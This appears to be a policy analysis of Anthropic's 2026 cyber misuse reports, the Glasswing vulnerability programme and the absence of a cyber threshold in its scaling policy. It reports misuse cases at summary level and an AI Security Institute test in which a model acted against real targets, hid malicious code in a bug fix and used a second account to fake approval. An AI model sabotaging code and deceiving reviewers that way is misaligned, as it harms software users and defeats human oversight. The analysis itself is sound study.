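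Most of these users wanted help preparing for attacks. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into, but they had some of the highest scores. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score, so a novice could get nearly as much dangerous help as an expert.

Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Because the score is a sum, an account can also rank fairly high without having harmed anyone. The study is good evidence that Anthropic was catching more worrying users, but weaker evidence of how much damage they did.

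Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes attacks in much more detail. In one case, Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking operator to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products missed it. Attackers usually have to spend time and money on new tools once defenders learn to recognize the old ones, but with this system, making new tools took little time or money.

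Another case involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same operation, the attacker copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The evidence is better than it was in November 2025, when the main example was a well-resourced state group. The newer cases include a lone activist who used stolen access keys to attack several victims. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and the Russian group and ShinyHunters already had plenty of experience.

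The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This fits its claim that the safeguards work, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it notices. It also argued that the risk from AI was "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning all the stages of an attack, than in developing exploits alone. Anthropic had withheld Mythos mainly because the model could find and exploit zero-days, but by September the harm Anthropic saw came largely from attackers using weaker models to speed up ordinary attacks.

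In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations during the company's own misconfigured cyber tests, as its *Security* page notes.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start on fixing flaws. After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic believed the true number was at least five times higher.

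Progress was slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. But Techzine reported that by May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about, and some had asked the company to slow down.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes in early November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings, but only 15 of the fixes, in the previous two months. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) publicized these figures. They are bad for open-source software, but they don't measure Glasswing as a whole, because the ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's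 open-source scans. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the number of fixes in the ledger.

Anthropic largely accepted this. On 8 October it launched the Cyber Mission, a long-term effort to help defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The admission weakens the defensive argument it made in 2024. AI was now finding flaws much faster than people could fix them, and any attacker who finds an unpatched flaw can still exploit it.

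As part of the Cyber Mission, Anthropic offered open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. VulnCheck objected that this leaves maintainers to work out which reports are real. Early results from curl, a widely used data transfer tool, support the objection. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. One project can't show how well the scanner works in general, but every false report takes time that volunteers could have spent on a patch.

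## Why does the policy still have no cyber threshold?

Anthropic removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document. It did not explain why in the new policy or in the blog post that introduced it. Most likely, it did so because it reserves the policy for a few dangers it considers more extreme than cyberattacks, or harder to foresee. This explanation fits the criteria Anthropic has published for choosing which risks to cover, but it fits less well with how the company has handled its own models since the rewrite.

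### The February 2026 rewrite

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place once a model reached a threshold, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that rule. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

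The new policy still has a table of capability thresholds, but each threshold now comes with two sets of measures. The first set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second contains measures it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promised two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how much catastrophic risk remains after safeguards.

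An appendix still includes a duty to delay development, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model could be better at hacking than any other in the world without triggering this duty. Even when a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must delay only if it clearly has the lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

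In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. Five days later it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public. The new wording allowed for such a decision but did not require it.

The changelog describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the blog post. In the post, Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic did not mention the cyber entry or its 2024 aim of working out a cyber threshold. The rewrite dropped the cyber entry and also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds.

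### The four thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning models that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
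| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports |
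| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

Anthropic revised the policy three times between announcing Mythos in April and publishing this version. Two of those revisions redefined thresholds, for novel weapons in May and for automated research in July. Both came after Anthropic had decided that a model was too good at hacking to release, but neither added a cyber threshold.

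Adding a cyber threshold would have less effect today than in 2024, because crossing a threshold no longer requires a fixed set of safeguards. But Anthropic would have to state a plan for cyber, assess the remaining risk in every Risk Report, and discuss whether its models had crossed the threshold. It could do much of this without changing the policy, since the four listed threats are only the minimum that a Risk Report must cover.

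The policy does cover cyber misuse indirectly. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with their models. That would include harm through hacking. But the recommendation applies only to very advanced AI, and Mythos could exploit zero-days long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers.

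### What counts as a catastrophe

In a footnote, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the risk of the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The 2023 policy's definition was less strict, and a long wave of ransomware could have met it through cost alone. To meet the new definition, the ransomware would have to do something like bring down payment systems or power supplies across much of the world.

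So the definition rules out most cybercrime, but not a large enough attack on infrastructure. It can't explain the omission by itself.

The same footnote leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. One of the laws it names is California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Its definition explicitly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

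Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to address California law, covers cyber offence alongside CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic therefore manages cyber as a catastrophic risk under that law but not under its own policy. The two positions are consistent, because a billion-dollar attack would not destabilize the world, but they make it harder to argue that cyber is unsuited to this kind of framework.

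### Cyber in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a section for each of the policy's four threats and none for cyber. Anthropic judged the risk to be low or very low in all four. In an appendix, it mentioned its monitoring of AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example of its work on other risks, and argued that concentrating on a few threats would produce better safeguards than spreading itself thin. It chose those threats by:

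- how damaging and how likely they are;
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger from existing technology;
- whether they seem realistic given the history of similar attacks;
- other factors, such as whether work on one threat helps with others, and how much warning the threat gives.

This is the closest Anthropic comes to an explanation, although it does not explicitly apply the criteria to cyber. If we apply them ourselves, the best reason for leaving cyber out is that Anthropic would get early warning. Cyberattacks happen every day, and Anthropic can watch them grow more serious in its own misuse data, whereas the first sign of an engineered pandemic might be the outbreak.

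The damage criterion is less clear-cut. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A doubling of ordinary cybercrime could cause about as much damage, by Anthropic's own 2025 estimate of what cyberattacks cost. The comparison is rough because the 1% was an illustration and nobody knows how much crime AI will add, but it suggests that Anthropic gives more weight to the worst case than to the average cost.

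The 186-page August report also has no cyber chapter, rating or threshold. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls cyber the biggest single driver of change in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

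In the most important of these incidents, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, after removing the usual safeguards and giving the models internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious one, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised the rating as a precaution.

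That rating covers models that do harm on their own initiative. It does not cover people using Claude to attack others, which was the subject of the 2024 cyber entry and of Anthropic's threat reports. Yet when Anthropic weighed benefits against risks, it counted its handling of Mythos Preview, including Project Glasswing, among the benefits of being a leading AI developer. It did not rate the risk of cyber misuse, which that work addressed.

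Other parts of the report group cyber with biology. Anthropic assesses attempts to copy its models' abilities partly by how much the copy improves at coding, cyber offence and biology, which it considers high-risk. It also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because hacking campaigns and weapons projects may only become visible across many requests.

### The case for leaving cyber out

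The most obvious argument is that the harm from a cyberattack is large but recoverable. A company can restore its data and rebuild its network, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. Others have reconstructed this argument; Anthropic has not made it in the policy, though its definition of catastrophe suggests it. The argument works well for theft and most ransomware, but less well for attacks on hospitals and power grids, where people may die before anyone restores the system.

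Anthropic argued in 2024 that defenders would benefit from the same abilities as attackers. Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws has since weakened that argument.

Anthropic has also argued that capability thresholds are hard to measure, though it was writing about thresholds in general and used biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

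Cyber ability should be easier to measure in one respect, because a tester can check whether an exploit works without hurting anyone. Anthropic had also described two informal levels of cyber ability in May 2025, which a threshold could have built on. It is harder to estimate how much damage a given skill would lead to. In its September threat report, Anthropic judged AI's contribution to attacks by their speed, scale and depth. A threshold based on finding zero-days would have covered Mythos but missed most of the cases in that report, in which attackers used weaker models.

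Finally, one could argue that a threshold is unnecessary because Anthropic already has safeguards. This argument is also a reconstruction, but a lot of evidence supports it. Anthropic uses cyber classifiers, vets access and has withheld Mythos Preview. After the security incidents involving its models, it also set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

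But these measures can fail. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. A cyber threshold might not have prevented this, but restricting access to Mythos was the main protection against its misuse at the time.

### The case for a threshold

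In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models". He understood the argument that cyber is "insufficiently catastrophic" on its own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to deal with it. He did not explain why, and the arguments that follow are not all his.

One argument for covering cyber is that hacking can lead to the catastrophes the policy does cover. Anthropic relies on filters to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons, and a thief who stole a model's weights could run it without them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current security is not designed to stop state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and the company said that no leading AI developer can stop them yet. Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than defences. If models like Mythos help more groups build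 such chains, the weights will become harder to protect. By Anthropic's own criteria, cyber should have a stronger case for inclusion because progress on it would help with the other threats.

Another argument is that if cyber risk is serious enough for Anthropic to restrict who can use a model, it seems serious enough to deserve a rating. Anthropic could reply that it restricts models for many harms that fall short of catastrophe, and that the policy was never meant to cover all of them. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open how large the cyber risk would have to become before the policy applied.

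Anthropic also has the discretion to loosen its cyber safeguards without breaking the RSP. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. A cyber chapter in the Risk Report would extend this modest requirement to Anthropic's cyber filters and access rules.

A threshold would not entirely remove Anthropic's discretion, because Anthropic can rewrite thresholds too. Until May, the novel weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now it covers only AI that can stand in for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, by Anthropic's account, its models may now give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold.

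thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the danger is obvious. Mythos fits the second half of that prediction, since Anthropic withheld it without any threshold at all. He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a line should not count.

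The same contractor chats show what a formal category can add. For almost a year, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block biological weapons work. The same setting that turned off the filters also stopped the models' logs from recording what they would have flagged. Because biological weapons have their own chapter, Anthropic had to consider what the gap meant for its risk rating, and changed its February assessment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has no such rating for cyberattacks, so it would have had none to correct if its cyber filters had failed in the same way.
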